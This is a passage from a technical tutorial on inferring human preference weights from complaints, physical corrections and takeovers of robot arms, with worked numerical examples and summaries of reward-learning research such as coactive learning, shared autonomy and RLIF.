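| Cleo | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 93% | 31% | 69% |

In 20 trips along path C, Ana would complain roughly six times and Ben probably not at all. If we know σ is 1, Ana's two complaint rates determine w and c. Her 93% rate means that 3w − 3 − c is 1.5, and her 31% rate means that 3 − w − c is −0.5. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 4w − 6 = 2, so w is 2 and c is 1.5.

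If we don't know σ, we can't tell Ana from Cleo by their complaints about paths A and C, although Cleo has Ben's preferences. This is why we need path D, which is 2 seconds worse than C whatever a person's w. The change in the complaint rate between C and D therefore measures the noise. Ana's rate rises from 31% to 93%, which in the formula is a rise from −0.5 to 1.5. That is 2 units for 2 seconds, so σ is 1. Cleo's rate rises only to 69%, or 0.5 in the formula, so 2 seconds correspond to 1 unit and σ is 2.

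Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, solve a similar problem for language models. They want to estimate both the average quality of an answer and how much opinions of it vary. Comparisons alone cannot provide this, because multiplying all the averages and all the spreads by the same number leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Fang and colleagues add two labels to some answers, which record whether the answer exceeds a low and a high standard. If z₁ and z₂ are the values in the normal distribution that correspond to the shares above the two standards, then:

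spread = (high standard − low standard) / (z₁ − z₂)

The calculation with paths C and D is the same, except that the known difference of 2 seconds replaces the difference between the standards. Fang and colleagues could set their standards themselves because they took the labels from other reward models and from language models used as judges. A designer who works with complaints can get a known difference only by choosing behaviours that differ by a known amount.

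All this assumes that each person has one threshold for all complaints. People may be quicker to object to a risk to their laptop than to a delay of a few seconds. If the threshold c differs between the two, paths A and C give two equations for three unknowns, even when σ is known. Differences between groups in how readily they report problems can likewise be mistaken for differences in how much they care.

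### Errors in one direction

Complaints about a robot that always passes too close to the laptop give only lower limits on w, as the push from A to B did, while complaints about one that is always too cautious give only upper limits. If a system always errs in the same direction, complaints can show which way a weight should move but not when it has moved too far.

As the previous section showed, silence can supply the missing limit only if we know the threshold. A complaint can limit w even if we don't. When someone with B in mind complains about path D, B must be better than D by more than their threshold c. So w is below 5 whatever c is, as long as they don't complain just because they enjoy it.

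In theory, complaint rates can separate w from c even when all the errors are in one direction, if the errors vary. Suppose the robot also tries a path that takes 11 seconds, including 3 over the laptop. Ana would complain about it 69% of the time and Ben 50%. Telling Ana and Ben apart this way would take dozens of trips, and the result would depend on the threshold formula being accurate. Path C separates them more quickly because its error is in the other direction.

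Even a robot that chooses by worst-case loss can get stuck on a path the person likes less. After the push from A to B, it would switch to path C, as calculated above. Someone with w = 2 prefers B to C by only 1 second. If their threshold is 1.5 seconds and there is little noise, they never complain, and the robot stays on C. It could learn more by trying path D, which is 3 seconds worse than B for this person and would provoke a complaint. A designer therefore sometimes has to let the robot err further on the side of caution so that it can learn how much caution the person wants.

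### Can behaviour separate preferences from irrationality?

We could separate Ana from Ben because we assumed that c stays the same from path to path. Without that assumption, any value of w fits Ana's complaints. If w = 0, for example, she doesn't care about the laptop and prefers A to B by 3 seconds. To fit her complaints, we would then need a threshold of −4.5 on path A, which means she enjoys complaining about it, and a threshold of 3.5 on path C. These thresholds sound absurd, but the complaint rates can't rule them out.

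Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. We observe only the actions, and for any reward, some planner produces exactly those actions, so the actions alone can't rule out any reward. Whatever a helper does, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward that fits the observations. Watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because a new planner can explain the new behaviour too.

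Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't work either, because some very simple explanations are useless. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Another is that the person's only wish is to perform exactly these actions. A third is that the person wants the opposite of what we thought and always acts against their own wishes. If we flip the sign of both the reward and the planner, the predicted actions stay the same and the description becomes hardly any longer. Simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to prefer the view that Ana wants to protect the laptop over the view that she wants to ruin it and fails every time.

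The weakest part of this argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the useless ones, which they offer as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support. Human preferences could be very complex and still belong to the simplest account of human behaviour, which would then have to be complex too. But the argument from the reversed explanation does not depend on the conjecture, because that explanation is about as complex as the sensible one, however complex the sensible one is.

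Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that learning preferences is hopeless. People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. A learning system needs such assumptions too. In our example, it is enough to assume that people do not complain for pleasure, that their threshold is stable and that they complain about behaviour they consider worse than an alternative.

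These assumptions will be slightly wrong, so we need to know how much damage a small error can do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a pessimistic and an optimistic answer. In the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can produce a very large error in the weights. But to construct this case, they had to change the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appeared in the data. If the model and the real person both satisfy a smoothness condition, the damage is limited:

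expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2 / k) × average error of the human model

The model's error is a standard measure of how far its predicted probabilities are from the real ones. The number k measures how sharply the probability of a reaction changes with the weights, so the limit is tighter when people's reactions depend strongly on their weights.

Roughly, the condition requires that once a reaction has become less likely as a weight increases, it does not become more likely again as the weight increases further. The threshold model meets this condition for paths A and C if the person always has B in mind and w stays within a limited range. Bare complaints about path B can break it, because they are likely when w is low and the person would prefer A, unlikely when w is in the middle, and likely again when w is high and the person would prefer C. A designer who relies on bare complaints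 therefore can't count on this guarantee.

Hong and colleagues tested the optimistic answer in simple grids and a spacecraft-landing game, with simulated biases and with real human players. They found that small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the reward. This is reassuring for a designer whose model is nearly right, but it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. Hong and colleagues assume that the right weights would be identifiable with the right model of the person, and we can't tell from behaviour alone how close our model is to it.

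One way to find out is to watch people in situations where we already know what they want. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) investigates this approach. A program learns people's biases from how they act in tasks with a known reward, then infers their preferences in other tasks. To measure c this way, a designer could pay volunteers according to a published score and record how large a loss they accept before they complain. This still assumes that they complain in the same way about losses that matter to them personally.

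Measuring people's habits can prevent errors and also reveal more about what they want. According to *Human irrationality* (2021), the specific ways people depart from rational behaviour can provide this extra information if the model describes them correctly. Wrongly assuming that people are rational can lead to worse estimates than ignoring their behaviour altogether.

### A checklist before collecting data

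1. List the behaviours that people will see, and the alternative they will probably have in mind for each. Write down how the features differ between the two. If a feature never differs, or always changes in step with another, complaints cannot determine its weight, and you need another setting.
2. Count the unknowns: one for each weight you want to learn, one for c and one for σ. You need at least as many behaviours as unknowns, and each has to provide an equation that the others do not already imply. With four weights to learn, that means at least six behaviours.
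3. For every weight, include behaviour that errs in each direction. Where one direction is dangerous, plan to get that evidence from comparisons instead.
4. Simulate people whose weights and thresholds you know, generate their complaints and try to recover the numbers. Include pairs like Ana and Ben. If the planned number of trips can't separate them, change the behaviours before you add more trips.
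5. Find the best behaviour under each of the weights that would remain possible, in the places where the system will actually work. If the worst-case regret is small enough, you do not need to know the weights any better.
6. Write down which assumptions the complaints cannot test, such as a stable threshold or the alternative people have in mind. Measure what you can in tasks where you know the stakes.

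## Updating the weights from corrections

A robot can adjust its weights immediately, during the trip, by comparing its planned path with the one a correction shows. Losey and colleagues' method keeps a single best estimate of the weights, because tracking a probability for every possible set of weights would take too long for an arm that has to respond within about a second.

### From a push to new weights

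The method has five steps:

1. The robot plans the path that scores highest under its current weights. It follows this path with some give, so that a person can push it aside.
2. When someone pushes the arm, the robot estimates the whole path that this person would have preferred.
3. It totals each feature along the preferred path and along the original path.
4. It changes each weight in proportion to the difference between the two totals.
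5. It plans a new path with the new weights and follows that path for the rest of the trip.

The fourth step is the heart of the method:

new weights = old weights + step size × (features of preferred path − features of original path)

The second step turns a push at one moment into a complete path:

preferred path = original path + size × A⁻¹ × push

Here "push" is a list with an entry for every moment of the trip, all zero except the one for the moment of contact. The matrix A ties each point on the path to its neighbours, so the path bends smoothly, as in Jeon and colleagues' model. The designer chooses the size, which sets how far the path bends.

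Suppose the robot starts with a weight of −1 on each second and −0.5 on each second over the laptop. This corresponds to w = 0.5, so it sets off along path A, and the person pushes it onto path B. Path B takes 3 seconds longer and spends 3 seconds less over the laptop. With a step size of 0.1, the weights change as follows:

weight on seconds: −1 + 0.1 × 3 = −0.7

weight on laptop seconds: −0.5 + 0.1 × (−3) = −0.8

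Paths A, B and C now score −10.2, −9.9 and −11.2, so the robot takes B on the next trip. The weight on time also changed, because the person accepted 3 extra seconds, which suggests that time matters less than the robot had assumed. The ratio of the new weights gives w ≈ 1.14, just above the lower limit of 1 that the push implies.

If we instead hold the weight on time at −1, following Losey and colleagues' convention, the first push brings w only to 0.8, and the robot takes path A again. A second push brings w to 1.1, and the robot switches to B. A step size that works with one convention can therefore be too small or too large for the other.

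A simpler robot could adopt the corrected path without learning weights. In Losey and colleagues' laptop simulation, such a robot improved its path bit by bit and needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person than one that learned weights. The weight-learning robot replanned the whole path after each push and avoided the laptop without help after four corrections. Learned weights also apply to objects that the robot has yet to reach, so after a push away from one obstacle, it keeps its distance from the next.

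### Deriving the rule

The rule follows from Bayes' rule and a few simplifications. Losey and colleagues assume that people choose a preferred path that scores well but stays close to the original, since a bigger change takes more effort:

P(preferred path) ∝ exp(score of preferred path − λ × squared distance from original path)

The number λ says how much people mind the effort. To turn this into a probability, one has to divide by the total over every path the person could have chosen, which is too slow to compute during a trip. Losey and colleagues use a standard approximation around the robot's own path, and the total then reduces to a term that depends only on the original path's score. The logarithm of the probability becomes:

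score of preferred path − score of original path − λ × squared distance from original path

They also assume that the true weights probably lie near the starting weights, with a normal distribution whose variance is the step size. The effort term doesn't contain the weights, so it drops out. The best estimate is then the set of weights that maximises:

sum over corrections of (score of preferred path − score of original path) − (squared distance from starting weights) / (2 × step size)

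A score is a weighted sum of features, so raising a weight by one unit changes the gap between the two scores by the difference in that feature. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule. The step size therefore reflects how far the designer thinks the starting weights could be from the true weights.

This derivation leaves out some of the evidence that earlier sections used. The rule has no term for silence, so the robot learns nothing from a trip on which nobody touches it. The rule also ignores how long the person waited before pushing. Losey and colleagues have the robot plan as if it were about to learn the true weights anyway, so it never tries a path, such as the overcautious path D, just to find out more.

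The fast rule was only slightly less accurate than a slower method that tracked probabilities, at least in a small simulation. When the simulated person followed the assumed model, the fast rule had a normalised regret of 0.62, compared with 0.55 for the slower method.

### Coactive learning and its guarantee

The same rule already existed for search engines and film recommendations. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) studied systems that present a result and receive a somewhat better one in return, as when a website suggests one film and the customer rents another. They called this coactive learning. Their algorithm, the preference perceptron, starts with all weights at zero. After every correction, it adds the features of the better result minus those of the result it presented.

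Shivaswamy and Joachims do not assume that the person shows the best option. They assume only that each correction captures at least a share α of the possible improvement. Take the person with w = 20 who pushes the arm from A to B. For this person the paths score −90, −33 and −16, so the push gains 57 out of a possible 74, and α is about 0.77. The algorithm doesn't need to know α. If every correction meets this condition, then after T rounds:

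average regret ≤ 2 × R × |w*| / (α × √T)

Here R is the largest possible length of a path's list of features, and |w*| is the length of the list of true weights. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The proof takes four steps:

1. The robot chose its own path because that path scored at least as high as the person's under the current weights. Adding the difference in features therefore increases the squared length of the weights by at most 4R². After T rounds, their length is at most 2R√T.
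2. Each update also raises the product of the learned weights and the true weights by exactly the amount the person gained from the correction.
3. The product of two lists can't exceed the product of their lengths, so the person's total gain is at most 2R√T × |w*|.
4. The total regret is at most the total gain divided by α. Dividing by T gives the bound.

The guarantee is loose. A single push was enough in the example above, but for the three cup paths and a person with w = 2 who always pushes the arm onto the best path, the bound falls below one second of average regret only after more than 5,000 trips. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no algorithm can beat the 1/√T rate on every problem. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) derives the rule differently, as a step that reduces a measure of disagreement with the person's choice, and reaches the same worst-case rate.

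The guarantee is weaker if people complain only when the loss exceeds some threshold c. Shivaswamy and Joachims allow corrections that fall short of the share α, but they add the shortfall to the bound. Each trip on which people stay silent therefore adds its loss to the bound, which then guarantees only that average regret will eventually fall to about c. The bound also assumes one fixed set of true weights, but the people who still correct a fairly good robot may be fussier than the rest.

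The method depends on corrections being real improvements, and Shivaswamy and Joachims checked this for web searches. They used records of 16 students who answered questions with Google, and treated each student's clicks as a correction that moved the clicked results to the top. According to human assessors' ratings, the corrected ranking was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. Corrections stayed accurate even for students who unknowingly received Google's results in reverse order.

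### Teaching a robot at a grocery checkout

Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) applied coactive learning to a robot arm in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*. Their Baxter robot moved groceries across a checkout counter. Good behaviour depended on the item. For example, an egg carton should stay upright and close to the counter, and a knife should stay away from people. The features therefore included pairs of properties, such as a heavy object passing over a fragile one, as well as the arm's posture and the movement's smoothness.

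People could correct the robot in two ways. They could look through its ranked list of planned paths on a screen and click the first one better than the top choice. Or they could switch the arm into a weightless mode and move one point of the path by hand.

Jain and colleagues tested the methods on 16 tasks, using 1,300 paths that an expert had rated from 1 to 5. They measured how well each method ranked the best paths first, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The coactive method averaged 0.89 over 20 rounds of feedback. The researchers' handwritten rules scored 0.57, and a planner that only avoided collisions scored 0.40.

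The most telling comparison is with a method that treated every correction as the best possible path. It scored only 0.45, because successive corrections contradicted one another under that assumption. This result favours the cautious interpretation of corrections, although the two methods also fitted the weights differently, which may explain part of the gap.

Five people also taught the real robot ten tasks each, stopping when they were satisfied with its top choice. They needed about three clicks and two arm corrections per task. On average, this took 5.5 minutes, and they rated the paths they had taught 3.8 out of 5. The study usefully complements experiments with a fixed goal because these people taught their own preferences, but five people is a very small sample.

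### When several corrections arrive at once

In the cup example, the robot changed its path after one push, so the person had no reason to push it again. Suppose the robot instead updates its weights only at the end of the day. It takes path A on three trips, someone pushes it onto B each time, and it then applies the three corrections together.

| Corrections applied | Weight on seconds | Weight on laptop seconds | w | Robot's choice |
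|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| One | −0.7 | −0.8 | 1.14 | B |
| Three in one batch | −0.1 | −1.4 | 14 | C |

The robot overshoots and chooses path C, although everyone who corrected it chose B. A fourth correction in the same batch would make it overshoot further by raising the weight on seconds to 0.2. The robot would then treat extra time as a benefit and choose the 18-second path D over C.

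The approximation in the derivation causes this. Under the simplified formula, a correction always moves the weights by the same amount, even if the new weights already explain it. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this because a choice that is already probable changes the weights only a little. Fitting that model to the same three corrections, with the same starting weights and variance, gives weights of about −0.66 and −0.84, so w is about 1.26 and the robot takes B.

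Shivaswamy and Joachims also showed that their bound on average regret grows by a factor of √k if the system updates only once every k rounds. Batches of three therefore require three times as many rounds for the same guarantee. A designer who has to work in batches can fit the full model, as above, or average the corrections in each batch instead of adding them, so that three identical corrections have the same effect as one.

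Even a single correction can overshoot if the step is too large. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, worked out when an update brings the weights closer to the truth. Write "error" for the true weights minus the current ones, and "change" for the difference in features. The condition is:

step size × (change)² < 2 × error × change

Suppose the weight on time stays at −1, the true laptop weight w is 2 and the robot starts at 0.5. The error in w is then −1.5 and the change is −3, so the step size has to be below 1. A step of 0.5 reaches the true weight exactly. A step above 1 overshoots and leaves w further from the true weight than before, and further corrections can make it swing back and forth. If the robot applies three such corrections in one batch, the limit drops to 1/3.

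The condition also fails when someone pushes in an unhelpful direction, whatever the step size. Mehta and colleagues therefore add a correction term to the update. Before the robot interacts with anyone, they simulate people with various preferences who push too hard or slightly off course, and train a neural network to adjust the update so that more of these pushes bring the weights closer to their true values. The designer has to guess both which preferences are likely and how people err. In their experiments, the method beat the alternatives as long as one of the two guesses was accurate.

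### A test with people who pushed a real arm

Losey and colleagues tested their basic rule with ten people and a robot arm that carried a cup. In one task the arm tilted the cup, in another it carried the cup too high above the table, and in a third it passed over a laptop. Each task used only two features, the length of the path and the feature that needed correcting. Each person corrected a robot that learned from pushes and, for comparison, one that gave way to pushes and then went back to its plan.

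People used less force and spent less time correcting the learning robot than the one that did not learn, and the cup's path came closer to the one they were supposed to teach. All three differences were highly significant. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated how well the learning robot understood them at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the other robot. However, they found the two robots about equally predictable, and the learning robot's sudden changes of behaviour puzzled some of them.

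The experimenters set the true objective themselves. They showed each participant the path the robot ought to take and asked them to get the robot to follow it with as little interaction as possible. This gave the experimenters a correct answer to measure against, but it also meant that participants never had to decide whether a flaw was worth correcting. The study therefore shows that the rule can recover a goal from deliberate pushes, but not that people's spontaneous pushes reveal their own tradeoffs. All ten participants also had technical backgrounds.

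### Accidental changes to other features

It is hard to push a seven-joint robot arm so that only one thing changes. Someone who pushes a cup down towards the table may also tilt it, and under the basic rule the robot then learns that tilting is good. The person has to undo this with another push.

Losey and colleagues' remedy is to change only one weight per push. The robot scales the features to make them comparable, then updates the weight of the one that the push changed most. The next push can change a different weight. In a test, a simulated person wanted the arm lower but kept accidentally pulling it slightly towards their own body. They had to correct the robot at 5.24 moments on average when it updated every weight, and at 3.56 when it updated one at a time. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two versions behaved identically.

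Twelve people then tried both versions on the real arm, with three features: the path's length, the height above the table and the angle of the cup. In one task only the weight on height was wrong, and in the other the weights on both height and angle were wrong.

| | One weight wrong | Two weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overall match with the true weights | No significant difference | One at a time was better |
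| Cup angle on the final learned path | One at a time was better | One at a time was better |
| Height on the final learned path | Updating all weights was better | One at a time was better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one at a time | Fewer with one at a time |

People felt they had less to undo when the robot updated one weight at a time, but they used about as much force and time with either version. They knew which version they were using, which may have influenced their ratings. As in the first study, the experimenters chose the true objective.

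The one-at-a-time rule can also miss information about tradeoffs. In the notebook example, the person pushes the arm onto a path that spends 3 seconds less over the laptop and 2 seconds more over the notebook. If they overlooked the notebook, the robot should ignore that part of the change. But if they noticed the extra time over the notebook and accepted it, the push shows how much of it they will trade for less time over the laptop. The rule changes only the weight on the laptop in either case. It therefore works best for people who fix one fault at a time, and less well for those who knowingly trade one thing for another.

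### Features the robot does not measure

Sometimes people correct a robot for a reason that none of its features captures. If the robot measures a cup's height but not its angle, a person who straightens the cup will also change its height a little, and the robot will attribute the push to height. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way for the robot to notice when this happens.

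When someone pushes the arm, the robot calculates the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If the real push was much stronger, the person was probably trying to achieve something else. The robot's confidence that it understands the push is:

confidence = k / (2λ × (strength of push² − strength of gentlest push²))

Here k is the number of directions the person can push in, and λ again measures how much people mind the effort. Suppose k is 2, λ is 1, and a push of strength 3 would have been enough. An actual push of strength 3.1 gives a confidence of about 1.6, while one of strength 5 gives only 0.06.

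To interpret a confidence value such as 0.06, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct particular features, and recorded how the confidence differed between features in the robot's model and features missing from it. The robot uses these data to estimate the probability that the features in its model explain a push, and multiplies the usual update by that probability. The weights therefore get the full update from a push that these features explain well, and hardly change after one that they explain poorly.

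Another 12 people tested this on a real robot arm. When the robot lacked the feature they wanted to correct, the new method led to significantly lower regret than the ordinary rule, and people noticed fewer unwanted changes. When the robot had the feature, the method's extra caution made no significant difference. The method prevents the robot from learning something false, but it does not teach the robot what the person wanted.

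The method can also fail to detect a missing feature if a known feature is correlated with it. In another experiment, people showed the arm how to keep a cup away from their body, but the robot did not measure that distance. Some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop mattered. The method also cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people push.

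Once the robot detects that a feature is missing, it can ask for help. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), the person teaches the missing feature by moving the arm from a place where the problem is severe to one where it is gone, for example from above the laptop to a comfortable distance away. A neural network learns a feature whose value falls steadily along each movement. Every pair of positions in a movement counts as a comparison, so one movement with 39 positions provides 741 comparisons. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then uses the push it could not explain to update that weight.

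In three tasks on a real arm, this produced a more accurate reward than training a neural network on complete demonstrations. Twelve people without expertise in the method taught three features to a simulated arm, using ten movements per feature. Their features were less accurate than an expert's but far better than random ones. But the researchers had told them what to teach, and a vague feature such as comfort might be much harder to demonstrate.

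A robot that learns a new feature whenever it can't explain a correction may end up with too many. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) considers a robot that learned to avoid a laptop while a vase stood on it. When someone later moves the laptop, the robot may not recognise that its old feature still applies. The paper's method first checks whether an existing feature could explain the correction if that feature moved with one of the objects. If so, the robot adjusts that feature. Otherwise, it asks for a new one.

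### Corrections that make sense only together

The derivation above treats each push as separate evidence about the weights. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk et al., 2021) describes a case where this fails. Two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong part of a table. The person can push only one arm at a time, so the first push towards the right place also squeezes or stretches the bag. The second push, on the other arm, restores the bag's shape. A robot that interprets the first push alone infers that the person doesn't care about squashing the groceries.

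A robot that learns only from the final path learns nothing during the task, and that path may still contain stretches where the person could not get everything right. Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence of pushes. For each candidate set of weights, they add up the scores of all the intermediate paths, with more recent ones counting more, and subtract the effort of the pushes. They compare this total with the best total achievable with the same number of pushes under those weights. A squeezed bag is then only weak evidence that the person doesn't care about the groceries, because even the best possible sequence would have squeezed it briefly.

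Nine people corrected a real pair of robot arms in this task, and the robot inferred which of three sets of weights they were trying to teach. It was right 82% of the time when it used the whole sequence of corrections, 53% when it used only the final path, and 31% when it treated the pushes separately, which is no better than guessing among three options.

In a simpler simulation with 15 people and a single robot, the final path worked about as well as the sequence, because people could correct the robot almost completely. The sequence did better when there were two robots to coordinate. Finding the best possible sequence for each candidate also takes a lot of computation, which Li and colleagues do in advance for a limited set of weights. For a single arm with a few independent features, the basic rule may well be enough.

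### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

When a person drags a robot's arm away from a laptop, they also change the arm's posture, the length of its path and its distance from everything else on the desk. Any of these could be the reason for the correction. In the method from *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (October 2026), the robot instead repeats exactly the same movement while the person rearranges the objects in virtual or augmented reality until the path is acceptable. Only the objects that moved can then explain the improvement.

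The researchers tested this with a laptop the robot should avoid, next to a cup it could ignore. When they gave examples by moving the robot's arm, none of the learning programs identified the laptop as the only object that mattered. When they moved the laptop instead, one program learned a feature close to the true one. Two others identified the laptop but made the area to avoid much too wide, and an older program could not learn the feature at all. The researchers created all the examples themselves, so we don't yet know how ordinary people would choose between moving the robot and moving the objects.

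So far the method learns which features matter but not how much, though its designers suggest that edits could reveal the weights too. The person would have to stop moving the object as soon as the path became acceptable. Suppose the robot can take only path A or path C, and the person slides the laptop away until A is as good as C. If the cup still spends 3 seconds over the laptop on path A, then those 3 seconds are as bad as the 6 extra seconds that C takes, so w is 2. This edit gives a value for w, whereas an ordinary correction gives only a limit.

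The complaint threshold is a problem here too. A person who tolerates a loss of 1.5 seconds would stop once 3w − 6 equals 1.5, so their w is really 2.5. Many people, once they had a hand on the laptop, would probably just move it out of the way.

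## Learning from takeovers and shared control

The update rule for corrections uses only the change a person makes to the robot's path. A takeover also shows when the person stepped in and how long they had left the robot alone. Suppose the arm follows path A and the person tolerates exposure worth at most 3 seconds of delay. They let the cup spend one second over the laptop but take control at the end of the next second. Since they did not intervene after one second, w is at most 3, and since they took over after two seconds, 2w exceeds 3, so w lies between 1.5 and 3. A push from A to B would have shown only that w exceeds 1.

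But if the person needs a second to react, they must have decided after only one second of exposure, so w would be above 3, with no upper limit. To learn from the timing, a designer therefore needs a rough idea of how patient the person is and how quickly they react.

Methods of learning from takeovers differ in how much of this evidence they use and in what they produce. Some estimate what the person wants, while others train only a policy, a rule that picks the robot's next action in each situation.

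### When person and robot steer together

In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot adds its own movements to help. Nobody formally takes over, but a person who dislikes the help can steer against it, which works like a complaint.

Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, use the joystick input to infer which object the person wants. Their robot has a list of possible goals and a cost function that gives the remaining cost of reaching each one. It assumes that people mostly avoid wasted effort:

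P(input | goal) ∝ exp(−cost that this input wastes if this is the goal)

The wasted cost is the extra cost of making this movement first and then continuing in the best way. Suppose a movement wastes nothing if the person wants the cup and 2 units if they want the block. By Bayes' rule, the movement multiplies the odds of the cup over the block by e², or about 7.4. The calculation counts only the person's own input as evidence. If it also counted the robot's movements, the robot would assign more and more probability to whichever goal it was already helping with.

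The robot starts helping before it is sure of the goal. It averages the remaining cost over all the goals, weighted by their probabilities, and makes the movement that lowers this average most. If three bites of food lie on a plate, turning the fork downwards helps with all of them. Like the weight-learning robot in the previous section, the robot plans as if it were about to learn the true goal. Javdani and colleagues used this simplification to make the calculation fast enough to repeat 50 times a second.

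They compared this method with blending, a common approach in which the robot helps only once it is confident about a single goal. Ten people with experience in robotics used joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were significantly faster with the new method and moved the joysticks less. But they felt less in control, and they tended to prefer blending, though this preference was not significant.

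Some people who preferred blending often steered against the robot's help. In one recorded example, the person also opposed the help the robot would have given if it had known the goal. Javdani and colleagues suggest that their handwritten cost function did not match how this person wanted to do the task. Steering for that reason is a complaint about the weights, but the method can interpret it only as evidence about the goal. If someone steers the coffee sideways to keep it off the laptop, a robot that considers only destinations will infer that they want to put the cup somewhere else. If the robot already knew the destination, a designer could apply the same formula to a list of candidate values of w.

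In a larger study with a harder task, 23 able-bodied people steered a fork to one of three bites of food. The study also tested two more conditions, one with no help and one in which the robot did everything. Blending helped only 31% of the time, because the robot took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough. With the new method, people succeeded significantly more often than with blending or no help, and they finished faster. This time they also preferred it to blending. The fully automatic robot was faster still, but it chose the bite itself, and one participant objected that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

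In the feeding study, people also steered against the robot because it sometimes misjudged where the food was. When they tried to adjust the fork, the robot kept moving it back to the wrong place. A person who opposes the robot's help may therefore want a different goal or a different tradeoff, or may see better than the robot does. A learner that allows for only one of these explanations will attribute all the opposition to that one.

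### Treating quiet stretches as good enough

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) developed Expert Intervention Learning, which learns from the whole trip, including the parts where the person didn't intervene. They assume that people tolerate imperfect behaviour up to a limit and step in when the robot crosses it. The moment of a takeover then separates acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, as Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) describe the idea in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*.

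In this approach, the robot learns a cost for each action in each situation, subject to three kinds of constraint:

- An action that the person left alone costs at most B.
- An action just before a takeover costs more than B.
- An action that the person chose during a takeover costs no more than the alternatives.

A simple loss adds up the amounts by which the learned costs break these constraints:

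loss = sum over quiet steps of max(0, cost − B) + sum over steps just before takeovers of max(0, B − cost) + sum over takeover steps of max(0, cost of the person's action − cost of the cheapest alternative)

If the cost is a weighted sum of features, the first two kinds of constraint each cut the feasible region, as in the example at the start of this section, where B was 3. The third kind cuts it once for each alternative, so the method can recover weights. The method also takes silence to mean "good enough", which is more cautious than counting it as approval because it leaves room for something better. But the recovered weights depend on B. If B were 6 instead of 3, the same takeover would put w between 3 and 6.

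The designer also has to decide how long before a takeover the bad behaviour began. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), which learns a cost function from late takeovers, tested Expert Intervention Learning with windows of 5 and 30 time steps before each takeover. It counted only the steps outside the longer window as good. With a short window, the steps that caused the takeover may be labelled acceptable, while a long window discards some steps that were acceptable.

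The same paper also compared its method with one that learns a cost function from comparisons. Comparisons alone worked poorly, perhaps because there were too few of them, so the rival method also learned from examples of expert behaviour. It used at least as many comparisons as there were takeovers.

### A penalty for every takeover

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) base the reward only on when the person takes over. The robot receives a reward of −1 for its last step before a takeover and 0 for every other step. It then uses reinforcement learning to maximise its total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less. The person's actions during the takeover are added to the training data, but the method doesn't require the robot to copy them.

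Training a system to avoid takeovers suits people who can recognise a mistake but don't fix it in the best way, such as a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The car learns to stay out of such situations, whereas if it copied the driver it would learn to brake hard at the last moment.

Luo and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot hand that turns a pen and with two simulated walking machines. Simulated experts of varying skill supervised the robots. The main alternatives were DAgger, which trains the robot to copy the expert's actions in situations the robot itself reaches, and HG-DAgger, which lets the expert decide when to take over and trains the robot to copy the expert's actions during those takeovers. The table shows scores averaged over three levels of expert skill, on a scale where 100 is the score of a very good expert.

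| Task | RLIF | RLIF with takeovers at random moments | HG-DAgger | DAgger | Copying demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | 78 | 35 | 54 | 41 | 54 |
| Walking | 104 | 67 | 37 | 30 | 44 |
| Hopping | 109 | 91 | 49 | 43 | 65 |

RLIF's advantage was largest with unskilled experts. On the walking task, with an expert who scored only about 20, RLIF trained the robot to score 103, while HG-DAgger reached 12. However, these experts judged the robot much better than they could control it, because the simulation used a separate estimate of how good each action was to decide when they stepped in. The less accurate this estimate was, the worse the robot learned.

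A theoretical result makes the same point. If δ is how much worse than the expert's action the robot's action must be before the expert steps in, then:

regret ≤ smaller of (shortfall of the expert's judgement, shortfall of the expert's control) + δ × ε / (1 − γ)

The shortfall of the expert's judgement is the value lost by a robot that always does what the expert considers best, and the shortfall of their control is the value lost by one that acts as the expert does. The number ε measures how often the robot's actions differ from these two standards, and γ is the factor by which rewards shrink with each step of delay. The corresponding bound for DAgger contains only the shortfall of the expert's control. The complaint threshold appears here as δ, so the guarantee is weaker when the expert is more tolerant.

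Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm. After six rounds, which took about 20 minutes, the arm inserted a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in every test attempt. On a cloth-unfolding task, it reached 95% success after seven rounds.

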